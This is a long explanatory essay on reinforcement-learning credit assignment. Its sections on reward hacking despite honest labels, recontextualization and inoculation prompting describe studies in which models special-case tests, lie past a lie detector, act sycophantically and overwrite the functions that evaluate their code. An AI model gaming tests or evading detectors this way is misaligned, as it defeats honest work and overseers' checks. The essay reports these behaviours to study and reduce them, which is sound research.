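Here αᵢ(o) is how active shard i is when the agent observes o, and fᵢ(o, a) is the shard's bid for action a. When the agent has to learn mazes, the diamond shard could learn to bid for the right turns, but it might be simpler for a new shard with no connection to diamonds to take over. If that happened in task after task, the diamond shard could lose all its influence. Turner didn't find this likely and called it a quantitative matter. Turner also noted that people who take up a new activity don't usually lose their other important values.

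The formula allows both outcomes. After a rewarded turn, the gradient for αᵢ is the shard's bid for that turn minus its average bid over all turns. A diamond shard that bids equally for every turn gets no increase in activity, even if there is a diamond at the end of the maze. But the gradient for its bid is proportional to how active the shard already is, so an active diamond shard can learn the maze. A diamond at every reward reinforces the diamond shard only if the shard also influences the steps that lead there, which is more plausible if the agent expects the diamond and plans a route to it.

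### A reward hacker trained on honest answers

Language models allow a more direct test because they write out some of their reasoning before they answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained models only on honest solutions to programming problems, but the training still increased reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting how it is calculated).

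Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass that test only by treating its input as a special case, which counted as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini solved the problems under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the solution. It produced hacks 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and removed the remaining hacks, which left 146 examples.
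3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt.

After training, the model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same type. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, the same examples made the model hack less.

The difference probably comes from the reasoning. In the training examples, the model mentioned test cases in 50% of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and identified a test as incorrect in 20%. In one trace, it considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests and then implemented the correct logic.

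The policy-gradient formula shows how honest examples can have this effect. For a yes/no choice, the average push is q − p, where q is how often the training examples contain a yes and p is how often the model would currently choose yes under the training prompt. Suppose that, without the system prompt, the model states an intention to pass the tests in 10% of its answers and hacks in 15%. Since 32% of the training examples state the intention and none contain a hack, training pushes the stated intention up by 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22 and pushes hacks down by 0.15. Hacking can still rise overall if stating the intention makes a hack much more likely. The figures in the table are made up, except for the 32%.

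| | States an intention to pass the tests | Hacks after stating it | Hacks otherwise | Hacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| After training | 32% | 45% | 7% | 19% |

In this example, the model becomes more honest both with and without the stated intention, but it states the intention so much more often that it hacks more overall.

The same formula predicts that a model that already hacks often should hack less after training, because the push against hacks is larger. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4o then hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high hacking rates, hacked less. All of them hacked more than they did when trained with the system prompt in place.

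The effect also appeared in these other models, so subliminal learning can't fully explain it. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they show no obvious sign of it, usually when both models share the same origin. Subliminal learning may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

One reader objected that filtering may have left mostly problems that are hard to hack, which would make talk of hacking unusually prominent in the data. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this effect, because even if the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten solutions is honest. Another reader suspected that hacks had slipped through the filter. Azarbal had searched the examples by hand and removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed. The researchers had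 also seen the effect earlier in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge.

The training and test problems come from the same distribution, as the post says, but one reader pointed out that the researchers filtered out hacks only in training.

A more serious objection is that the post uses a weak standard for how much hacking bad examples can cause. It reports that honest examples without the system prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. But the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so that model could learn to hack when told to. The comparison with the untrained model doesn't have this problem.

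The researchers also didn't train models on the final answers alone or on answers with rewritten reasoning, though Azarbal agreed that both tests would be valuable. If the effect disappeared without the reasoning, that would be much stronger evidence that the reasoning caused it. The researchers don't think this mechanism explains why leading models hack today.

### Written reasoning and hidden computation

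Turner called the result a win for the view that reward reinforces earlier computations. A reader commenting on the post *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action* distinguishes two claims that this view combines. One is that the reasoning a model writes before answering affects how it generalizes, and the other is that the hidden computation that produced the text does.

The basic update credits every token in an answer equally, so rewarding an answer makes the reasoning written in it more likely. Methods that reward each reasoning step separately can change this, as "Estimating which actions caused the reward" describes.

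The claim about hidden computation is less secure. A gradient favors whichever weight changes most readily make the output more likely, and these may strengthen a different computation from the one that produced it. Suppose two computations inside a network feed into a yes/no output:

preference = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

The first computation is active at h₁ = 1 and has a weight of w₁ = 2. The second is active at h₂ = 3 but has a weight of w₂ = 0, so the preference for yes is 2 and comes entirely from the first. The probability of yes is 0.88. If the model says yes and gets a reward, the gradient is 0.12 for w₁ and 0.36 for w₂. If the weights increase by these amounts, the second computation accounts for 90% of the increase in the preference, even though it played no part in the answer.

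Turner's view fits the network's earlier layers better. The gradient for the weights inside a computation is multiplied by that computation's influence on the output. The first update therefore changes the weights inside the first computation but not those inside the second. In general, reward refines computations that already influence the output and brings in others that happen to be active. Turner revised the 2022 essay within months to say that reward isn't limited to reinforcing existing computations.

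The perfect-labels experiment tests the claim about written reasoning. It reveals little about hidden computation because the researchers removed the system prompt before training. During training, the network processed the old text in a new context, so it never repeated the computation in which the prompt had led it to think about tests. GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models hadn't produced the text, so they could learn only from the text and whatever computations it activated in them.

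The two claims would be hard to separate in practice if models always wrote down their real reasons. *Do models say what they learn?* cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that reasoning traces often omit the factors that drive a model's decisions. The post also gives reasons to expect reward training to make these traces more faithful, since training reinforces reasoning that reliably leads to correct answers and the model usually has no incentive to hide it. To test the claim about hidden computation directly, researchers would need two models that write the same text under the same prompt for different internal reasons. They could then reward both and see whether they generalize differently.

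### Recontextualization

Reversing the prompt change that made GPT-4o-mini hack more can mitigate specification gaming. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) generate answers under a prompt that discourages a misbehavior, score them with the unchanged reward function, and then train the model as if it had written them under a more permissive prompt. For example, the model answers under "be honest to the user" and trains on the same answer under "lie to the user".

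Suppose a model lies 25% of the time under a neutral prompt and 80% of the time when told to lie. If a flawed reward favors a particular lie, the update pushes the model towards lying with a strength of 0.75 (1 − 0.25) under the neutral prompt, but only 0.20 (1 − 0.80) under the prompt that asks for lies. If the reward favors an honest answer, the push towards honesty is 0.25 under the neutral prompt and 0.80 under the prompt that asks for lies. The same answers with the same rewards therefore teach the model more honesty when training uses the prompt that asks for lies.

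One test used a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. The researchers trained a reward model to prefer undetected lies to true answers and true answers to detected lies, so the best strategy was to lie without being caught. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this reward model with GRPO for about 300 steps. When they evaluated the results, they counted the reward for any deceptive answer as 0. Training with each of the four pairs of prompts they tried scored higher on this measure than ordinary training. Holding the model closer to its starting point could also prevent deception, but it kept the model from improving in other ways.

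Developers often don't know how good their reward is, so it also matters how much worse the method does than ordinary training when the reward is sound. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the method did slightly worse.

| Training | Deceptive answers | Reward, with deceptive answers counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 0.92 |
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 1.90 |
| Neutral prompt, then "lie to the user" | 6.0% | 1.71 |

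In another test, users told GPT-4.1-mini that they would grade its answers by easily exploited criteria, such as length or keywords. The researchers then trained the model on the highest-scoring of 50 answers. A general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better as the training prompt than a description of the specific exploit, so developers may not need to predict exactly what will go wrong. But the training prompt had to contrast with the prompt used to generate the answers. When the two were the same, the model exploited the criteria more than before, even if the prompt discouraged exploits. The version presented at the 2026 ICML conference also reports less sycophancy and fewer cases of models overwriting the function that evaluates their code.

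The method can weaken instruction following. In the lie-detector test, the training prompt told the model to lie every time, but only 25% of its answers were deceptive at the start, so the model may learn not to follow instructions. Azarbal and colleagues found some decline in instruction following in that test and a small one in the exploitable-criteria test. It also became harder to get the models to misbehave on request, a drawback for developers who need to test for misbehavior. The effect might fade over longer training runs, although they had not seen this.

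The perfect-labels result suggests that if a flawed reward favors a hack, training may also reinforce defiance in the model's reasoning. A model that hacks after being told not to may write reasoning such as "I know I shouldn't, but I will", and using a permissive prompt during training doesn't remove those words.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to a fixed set of examples. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to each training prompt, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

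In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model to use both Spanish and capitals. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. The two features appeared together in every example, like the coin and the end of the level, but the prompt changed which of them the model learned.

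Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the behavior less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. This is blocking, with the prompt as the tone. Suppose a model's general tendency towards a behavior is −3 in log-odds, a probability of 5%, and asking for the behavior adds 5, which raises the probability to 88%. Training continues until the probability in the training context is 99%. Without the inoculation prompt, the whole increase must come from the general tendency, so the behavior also appears 99% of the time in use. With the prompt, only a small increase is left to learn. If that increase is split equally between the general tendency and the response to the prompt, the behavior appears about 15% of the time once developers remove the prompt.

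This account predicts that prompts that elicit the behavior more strongly before training will inoculate better against it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between elicitation strength and inoculation in four cases. In a fifth, the model had not been trained to follow instructions, so none of the prompts elicited the behavior and the correlation couldn't help to choose among them.

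Wichers and colleagues also tested the method on a spurious feature. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the rest scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this correlation. Of the training prompts saying that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment, the best-worded one recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Prompts about food or shoe size did much worse, and specific wording did better than vague wording. Unlike tie training, the method therefore requires someone to identify the spurious feature. When a prompt asked the model to rely on ambiance, it did so more than an ordinarily trained model did, so it hadn't unlearned the feature.

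Small changes in wording can greatly affect how well inoculation works. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Preliminary results in two of the four settings suggested that longer training weakens the protection. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to comply when asked for the unwanted behavior.

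Both groups trained on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, a prompt that invites hacks also changes what the model writes, so there are more hacks to reinforce. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models hacked in nearly 100% of cases during training under such a prompt, and in almost none after it was removed. Azarbal and colleagues, by contrast, found that using one prompt for both generation and training increased exploitation, even when the prompt encouraged it. *Steering RL Training* describes a harder setting, in which Qwen3-4B learns within 80 to 100 steps to overwrite the function that tests its code, without being prompted to. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, cite work that found only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They also report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude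 Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### When the prompt comes back

The blocking account implies that inoculation ties much of the learning to the prompt rather than preventing it. Africa and Holmes tested this using a version of inoculation that adds clean examples to the training data. Their models were trained on reckless advice, which can also make a model misaligned in unrelated areas. In the tests that could show a difference, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned when a user typed in the inoculation prompt. Similar wording can also bring back the trained behavior. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), even a negated version of the training prompt often did so, though the strength of the effect varied widely between runs.

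Africa and Holmes replace the English inoculation prompt with a new token that users can't type. They first teach the token's meaning to a frozen model, using matched answers with and without the unwanted behavior. They then use the token as the inoculation prompt and delete it before deployment. With this method, typing the English prompt produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time. In the extreme-sports test with a Qwen model, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%.

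The method failed on sycophancy. Without inoculation, the Qwen model endorsed a user's wrong answer 29.8% of the time. English inoculation with clean examples reduced this to 17.7%, but the new token reduced it only to 27.4%. In other tests, attackers with access to a model's weights could find unusual strings that partly restored the reckless advice in two of three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that the token leaves the behavior in the model but hides it behind inputs that users can't reach.

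## Estimating which actions caused the reward

Recontextualization and inoculation change the prompt under which a model learns from an answer, but the update still credits every part of the answer equally. Other methods estimate how much each action contributed to the reward.

Li and colleagues built a task that separates skill from luck. The agent makes 100 two-way choices, the first of which selects either the skill branch or the luck branch. On the skill branch, the last choice determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, while on the luck branch a coin flip determines it. The choices in between have no effect. An agent that has learned the right last choice earns 1 on the skill branch and an average of 1/2 on the luck branch, so it should take the skill branch.

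Suppose an agent that still chooses at random earns a reward of 1. On the luck branch, its last choice deserves no credit, because the other choice would have earned the same reward. Its last choice does deserve credit on the skill branch, where it determined the reward, and Li and colleagues argue that the first choice deserves credit too. REINFORCE with a baseline of 1/2 gives all 100 choices a credit of +1/2 on either branch, and only averaging over many episodes corrects this.

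Using the exact advantage would be better, if the learner knew it. For the last choice, it is +1/2 on the skill branch and 0 on the luck branch. For the first choice, it is 0 on both, because an agent that chooses at random earns 1/2 on average either way. That zero is correct for the current policy, but Li and colleagues object that it leaves out what the first choice could be worth if later choices were different.

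RUDDER, a method from 2019, assigns credit by comparing successive forecasts. A network learns to predict the return from the part of the episode seen so far, and each step gets the change in that prediction:

credit for step t = R̂(steps 1 to t) − R̂(steps 1 to t − 1)

An early decision can therefore get credit long before the reward arrives. But on the luck branch, the prediction rises from 1/2 to 1 when the coin lands favorably, so the choice at that step gets +1/2 credit for an increase it didn't cause.

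### Credit from hindsight

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare how likely an action is before and after the outcome is known. The first probability is the policy's own, π(a|s). The second, h(a|s, y), is the probability that the agent took action a in situation s, given that it later reached situation y. By Bayes' rule,

h(a|s, y) / π(a|s) = P(y|s, a) / P(y|s)

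The ratio is above 1 if the action made y more likely, below 1 if it made y less likely, and exactly 1 if it made no difference. A network can learn h from past episodes by predicting which action the agent took from where it ended up. The advantage is then

A(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̄(s) + E[Σ γᵏ (h(a|s, s_k)/π(a|s) − 1) r_k]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, r̄(s) is its average over the policy's actions, and the sum runs over all later steps k. Rewards that the action did not affect contribute nothing.

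For example, suppose an agent picks up a key in 20% of episodes and opens a door in half of those, for a reward of 1. The door never opens without the key, so after each success h is 1 for taking the key and the ratio is 5. Without discounting, taking the key gets a credit of 4 from each success, and leaving it gets −1. Since 10% of episodes succeed, the average credits over all episodes are 0.4 and −0.1. These are the true advantages, because taking the key is worth 0.5, leaving it is worth 0, and the policy's average reward is 0.1. The agent learns about both actions from each success, although it took only one of them.

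A second version uses the return in place of the later situation and credits the action taken with (1 − π/h) times the return. Its proof requires every action to be able to produce every possible return. The skill branch violates this condition because the wrong last choice never earns 1. For an agent that chooses at random, the formula correctly gives the right choice +1/2, but it gives the wrong choice 0 instead of −1/2.

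The version based on later situations has a different weakness, identified by Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?* A detailed description of a situation often reveals which actions led to it. If every sequence of actions leads to a different situation, h is 1 for the action taken, A, and 0 for all others. The contribution of a later reward r to the update is then

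Σ ∇π(a|s) (h/π − 1) r = r ∇π(A|s)/π(A|s) − r Σ ∇π(a|s) = r ∇log π(A|s)

because the gradients of the probabilities add up to 0. This is REINFORCE again, with all its noise. A language model is an extreme case, since its situation includes every token it has written. Crediting tokens for leading to a particular text would always reduce to REINFORCE.

Meulemans and colleagues' method, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), measures an action's contribution to a rewarding outcome u instead. This can be the reward itself or the object that provided it:

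w(s, a, u) = P(u|s, a) / P(u|s) − 1

The coefficient shows whether the same reward was more likely after this action than under the policy's usual mix of actions. Suppose an agent picks a flower on its way to the door. The earlier method credits this action because it contributes to the situation "at the open door with a flower", but COCOA gives it no credit because it doesn't make a reward of 1 more likely.

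COCOA's average update is correct as long as u contains everything needed to predict the reward. For tasks with one decision and one final reward, Meulemans and colleagues prove that the noise is lowest when u is the reward alone. The noise rises as u reveals more about earlier actions, up to the level of REINFORCE. When different objects give the same reward, the reward alone can be too coarse, and COCOA can use a learned representation of the object instead.

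COCOA applies the coefficient only to later rewards and credits an action with the whole reward of its own step, as REINFORCE does. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that also reweights the immediate reward. The paper tests it on a 50-step version of the umbrella problem in which the first choice changes the final reward by 0.04, while every step before the last gives a reward of −0.08 or 0.12 at random. Even with exact hindsight probabilities, COCOA learned much more slowly than the corrected version. In a one-step test with two actions, the correction reduced the variance of the update from 5.99 to 0.11.

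The correction isn't always an improvement. COCOA can be less noisy when high immediate rewards tend to be followed by low ones. Ramesh and colleagues also found that ordinary methods with a critic are still preferable when informative feedback comes soon after an action. Because h depends on the policy, the hindsight network has to keep relearning it from recent episodes as the agent improves.

### Replaying the episode with other actions

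Hindsight ratios describe averages over many episodes. Li and colleagues instead replay a single episode with some of its actions replaced by fresh choices, usually from the agent's own policy. If Y is the original return and Y_Z is the return after replacing the set of actions Z, the joint contribution of those actions is

f(Z) = Y − Y_Z

One method divides credit among the actions using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. If the actions are replaced one at a time, an action's credit is the loss that its replacement adds, averaged over every possible order of replacement.

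The skill-and-luck task is small enough to work out by hand, because the choices in the middle get no credit. Take a successful episode on the skill branch by an agent that chooses at random:

- If only the first choice is replaced, the new choice is the same half the time, and the reward stays at 1. Otherwise the agent lands on the luck branch, which is worth 1/2. The average is 0.75, a loss of 0.25.
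- If only the last choice is replaced, the average reward is 0.5, a loss of 0.5.
- If both are replaced, the loss is also 0.5.

If the first choice is replaced before the last, each accounts for a loss of 0.25. If the last choice is replaced first, it accounts for the whole loss of 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives the first choice a credit of 0.125 and the last choice 0.375. The table lists the first choice's credit followed by the last choice's, assuming that the coin lands before the last choice.

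| Method | Skill branch, reward 1 | Luck branch, reward 1 | Luck branch, reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, baseline 1/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 and −0.5 |
| Exact advantage | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Counterfactual Shapley | 0.125 and 0.375 | 0.25 and 0 | −0.25 and 0 |

The first choice gets a credit of 0.125 after a success on the skill branch. This is more than its average credit on the luck branch, as Li and colleagues want, but only half the 0.25 it gets after a single lucky flip. A failure on the skill branch gives it −0.125, so its average there is 0 if the agent chooses at random. In this example, the Shapley credits therefore average out to the advantage and differ from it only within single episodes.

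Li and colleagues report that, of the methods they tested, only the advantage and their own method gave zero credit to the last choice on the luck branch. But the exact return-based hindsight ratio for that choice is 1, and COCOA's exact coefficient is 0, so both methods should also give it zero credit. The discrepancy probably comes partly from how the experiment defined or estimated the earlier methods' credits.

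Training on these credits also provably leads to the same best policy as training on the original rewards, as long as the policy that supplies the replacements is treated as fixed during each update. If the replacements come from the agent's own policy, the credits in an episode add up to zero on average for every policy. Comparing total credits then can't show which of two policies is better, though the credits can still guide changes to a policy.

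### Results and the assumption about chance

Li and colleagues built their credits into proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm with a critic. They compared the result with ordinary PPO, REINFORCE and eight earlier credit assignment methods, including COCOA, RUDDER and both hindsight versions. In the skill-and-luck task without added noise, several of these matched or beat the Shapley method. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each of the 100 rewards. The total noise over an episode has a standard deviation of about 29, while the two branches differ by only about 0.5 even for an agent that always makes the right last choice. With this noise, the Shapley method succeeded more often than all the others, and PPO and REINFORCE failed.

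In a simpler task, only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The Shapley method succeeded in every run, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%.

Another test used a chain of up to 25 moves, with a shortcut at every move that ended the episode for about half the final reward. All methods started with one example of a complete success. Only the Shapley method worked on chains longer than 10 moves, and only when it also replayed the episodes with the largest credits more often. Its performance still declined on the longest chains, because a replay with several random replacements almost never reaches the end.

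Each replay takes about as much simulation as another episode. In the skill-and-luck task, one replay per episode doubled the simulation per episode, but the agent needed at most a quarter as many episodes. In the chain task, the method used 16 replays per episode and needed more simulation overall than competing methods.

The credits also depend on which policy supplies the replacements. Li and colleagues calculated the credits for a 13-step route through a small maze, where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. When the replacements came from a random policy, nearly every step got similar credit, since any mistake could have ruined the attempt. The steps after the door got almost no credit when the replacements came from a policy that could already walk to the goal but couldn't use keys.

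Replaying an episode requires an assumption about which chance events would have occurred. Li and colleagues assume that chance events after different actions are independent. As long as the replay matches the original, it reuses the original chance events, so their effects cancel out in Y − Y_Z. Once the situation or the action differs, the replay draws new chance events. The new draws don't change how often each outcome occurs, but they can change the credit assigned within an episode.

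If the coin on the luck branch landed after the last choice instead of before it, a different last choice would trigger a new flip under the replay rule, and that flip might come up tails. The last choice would then get a credit of about 0.19 after a lucky episode and −0.19 after an unlucky one, although it has no influence on the coin. The benchmark avoids this because the coin's reward comes at the second step. If the same coin would have landed the same way after either choice, the right credit is 0, but the agent can't tell from its experience whether it would have.

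### Crediting steps of reasoning

The Shapley method needs a simulator that can restart from any point. A language model comes close to having one built in, since it can reread the first part of an answer and write a new ending. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use this to measure the value of each reasoning step. At every boundary between steps, the model writes K new endings, normally nine, and the share that reach the right answer estimates the value:

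V̂(s_t) = (R₁ + … + R_K) / K

Every token in a step then gets the advantage

Â_t = r_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

where r_t is 0 until the final step. If 2 of 9 endings succeed before a step and 7 of 9 after it, the step gets 5/9, or about 0.56. Most steps in the models' solutions made little or no difference to the chance of success. A plan that the model writes down and never uses would therefore get almost no credit, whereas GRPO would reinforce it along with the rest of a correct answer.

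Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on two standard sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Their method reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and several other methods.

| Model | Length of each training round, compared with PPO | Training steps to match PPO's best accuracy | Total time to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | up to 5 times | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
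| DeepSeekMath 7B | up to 2 times | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less |

VinePPO also doesn't use PPO's critic, which needed 112 GB of memory for the larger model. Sampling nine endings per step worked better than sampling three or one, and made training faster overall despite the extra text it had to generate.

The critic was the weak point of PPO. It explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, which made it well trained by the usual measure. To test it, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and used 256 endings to find out which was best. For most of training, the critic picked the best step hardly more often than chance. It had probably learned to tell easy problems from hard ones, which explains much of the variation in returns but doesn't help compare two steps in the same solution.

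Estimates from nine endings are also rough, with a standard error of 17 percentage points when the true chance of success is 50%. Yet 70% to 90% of the estimates were within 5 points of the true value. An estimate from nine endings can't be that close to a true value of 50%, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 (44%) and 5/9 (56%). This suggests that the models were usually almost certain to succeed or fail from a given step, which makes the value easy to estimate.

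Several methods need less computation because they avoid generating new endings throughout training. A process reward model is a network that scores each reasoning step. Zhang treats such models as a form of credit assignment, since they divide the final reward among the steps. Math-Shepherd, an early example, used sampled endings to label steps as good or bad, then trained the scoring network on these labels. If a step's value is the sum of later scores, a model can make up for one fatal error with many safe, high-scoring steps. PURE uses the lowest later score instead. SPRO removes a step and measures how much the chance of a correct answer falls. The SPRO paper reports 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO.

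Other researchers have tried to fix the critic. *TPPO* (October 2026) changes how the critic learns values, without requiring new endings or labels for individual steps.

### Crediting the turns of an agent

For a model that uses tools, restarting means restoring everything it has acted on. Resetting a container or a browser can take seconds to minutes, and a web page may have changed in the meantime. Many methods for agents therefore credit whole turns and avoid running real alternatives. Zhang's survey covers 56 papers that propose credit assignment methods and 13 closely related ones, all published since January 2024. The table shows some of the approaches.

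| Method | How it credits a turn | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Compares attempts that passed through the same state | States that recur across attempts |
| AgentPRM | Uses changes in a critic's forecast | An accurate critic |
| SWEET-RL | Uses a critic that sees the correct answer | Correct answers during training |
| IGPO | Measures the rise in the log-probability of success | A good estimate of that probability |
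| C3 | Subtracts the estimated reward with the turn replaced | A model that can guess what would have happened |
| CARL | Updates only the choices the policy was unsure about | Uncertain choices being the important ones |

In IGPO, a search that raises the estimated chance of success from 20% to 60% gets a credit of log 3, or about 1.10, and one that raises it from 60% to 66% gets about 0.10. Like RUDDER, IGPO rewards luck. If a search fails half the time for reasons outside the agent's control, the agent gets more credit when the search works.

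AgentPRM reports 8 times better sample efficiency than with a process reward model trained on sampled endings. CARL reports matching full training with 72% fewer gradient updates. However, a model can be unsure about a choice that has little effect.

These figures don't show which method is best, because the studies used different models, tasks and budgets. Zhang checked 42 of the papers in detail. All but two compared their method with one that credits whole episodes, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget. Half reported how much extra computation credit assignment required. Ten repeated their training runs to measure how much the results varied, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty.

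### What records can and cannot show

Zhang defines the causal credit of an action as the difference in average reward between that action and an alternative taken from the same state:

Δ = E[reward after the action − reward after the alternative]

The first of two results in the survey gives conditions under which an experiment can measure this difference. The experimenter restores the same state twice, including anything hidden. One copy continues with the original action and the other with an alternative drawn from a stated distribution. Both then follow the same policy for the same length of time, with the same scoring and the same rules for chance events. The average difference over many pairs is an unbiased estimate of Δ. Sharing random numbers between the two copies affects only the noise in the estimate.

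The second result shows that records alone may not reveal even the sign of Δ. Suppose a server is in one of two modes, decided by a hidden coin Z, which is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The agent's action always equals Z, the reward is always 1, and the visible text is the same every time. Two different worlds fit these records:

| Hidden coin Z | Action taken | Reward | Reward for the other action in world A | Reward for the other action in world B |
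|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, action 1 always works. Taking it instead of action 0 gains 1 when Z is 1 and nothing when Z is 0, so the average effect is +1/2. In world B, action 0 always works. Taking action 1 instead gains nothing when Z is 1 and loses 1 when Z is 0, so the average effect is −1/2. The last two columns never appear in the records, so more episodes would not help tell the two worlds apart.

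The experimenter could tell world A from world B with one experiment, restoring the server with Z at 1 and trying action 0. The reward would be 0 in world A and 1 in world B. Without such an experiment, the records would have to include everything that influences both the action and the reward, and both actions would have to occur in each recorded state. Here the records leave out Z, and adding it would not be enough because the agent always takes the same action for a given value of Z.

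This limits methods such as C3, in which a language model predicts what would have happened after a different turn. The model has to fill in the last two columns from its general knowledge. Its predictions may be good enough to improve training, but the resulting credit depends on the model as well as on the environment. GiGPO has a similar problem when two attempts reach pages that look identical but have different underlying server states.

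Even with text, rereading up to a given point may not restore the model's exact state there. A model stores intermediate results for each token as it writes. Rereading recalculates them, and small numerical differences can lead to different endings. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) compares the two procedures using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Credit estimates from rereading disagreed with those from the stored results in 33.8% of 636 cases. Repeating the estimate from the stored results also gave a different answer in 15.1% of cases, so rereading accounts for a little over half of the disagreement. Estimates switched between helpful and harmful much less often, in 3.9% of cases with rereading and 1.1% with the stored results. VinePPO rereads the text, so strictly speaking its values are those of a model that restarts from that point, but its gains in accuracy show that they are still useful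 for training.

### Exact credit for an action leaves the features tied

Even with exact credit for every action, a learner couldn't tell whether to follow the coin or the end of the level, because following either one requires the same moves in every ordinary level. To separate the two features, an experimenter would have to restore a level, move either the coin or the end, and try a step in each direction. VinePPO and the Shapley replays change what the agent does next, but not the situation in which it chooses.

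## Learners that reason about why they succeeded or failed

A person who plays one ordinary coin level will probably guess that the coin gave the reward, because coins give rewards in many other games. Reflective credit assignment uses this kind of knowledge. The learner, or another model, reasons explicitly about why an attempt succeeded or failed, and then changes only what relates to the proposed cause. REINFORCE also makes irrelevant changes and relies on many episodes to cancel them out.

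Bayes' rule shows what prior knowledge contributes. For a possible cause C and an outcome O,

P(C | O) ∝ P(C) × P(O | C)

"The coin gives the reward" and "the end of the level gives the reward" predict the same outcome in every ordinary level, so the second factor favors neither. A player who starts out thinking the coin is 19 times as likely as the end to give the reward will still think so after a thousand such levels. The player happens to be right, but would be just as confident in the coin if the end gave the reward.

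Feedback in words can show what caused a reward in one trial, for example if someone tells the player that touching the coin earns the points. An error message that correctly identifies the faulty line in a 1,000-line program carries about 10 bits of information if every line was equally likely to be at fault, while a pass/fail reward carries at most one bit.

### How monkeys and people assign credit

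Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010), in *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, tested six macaques before and after three of them received surgical lesions to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. The monkeys chose among three pictures whose chances of giving a reward changed over time. After about 150 trials, a different picture became the most likely to give a reward.

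The lesioned monkeys did about as well as the others until then, but afterwards they failed to find the new best picture and stay with it. Depending on the reward schedule, they switched pictures 1.6 to 4.7 times as often as before surgery, so they weren't stuck on their old choice. Walton and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each choice from every pairing of a recent choice with a recent reward. Before surgery, the monkeys mostly credited a reward to the choice that had earned it, and gave a little credit to neighboring choices. The lesions greatly weakened the link between a reward and the choice that had earned it, but didn't change how much credit neighboring choices got.

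Spreading credit over recent choices does little harm while a monkey keeps choosing the same picture. Suppose a reward gives a credit of 1 to the latest choice, 0.7 to the one before, 0.49 to the one before that, and so on. If the monkey chooses picture A once and then earns a reward with picture B, B gets 1 and A gets 0.7. If it chooses A five times before B, A gets a total of 1.94, so the reward for choosing B favors A over B. The lesioned monkeys behaved much like this. After a reward for B, they were more likely to go back to A than they had been before surgery, and the effect grew with the number of earlier A choices.

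The review *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* places the critical region further to the side than the central orbitofrontal areas, and reports that disrupting it with ultrasound has a similar effect to a lesion.

Healthy people also spread credit to choices they know didn't cause a reward. In the first experiment in *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution* (Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues, 2016), shapes crossed a screen one at a time, and participants could select one for a small cost. They knew that any reward would arrive three seconds after the choice that earned it. Participants became much more likely to repeat choices they had made about three seconds before a reward, but also those they had made in the last second and a half, which they knew were unrelated to it.

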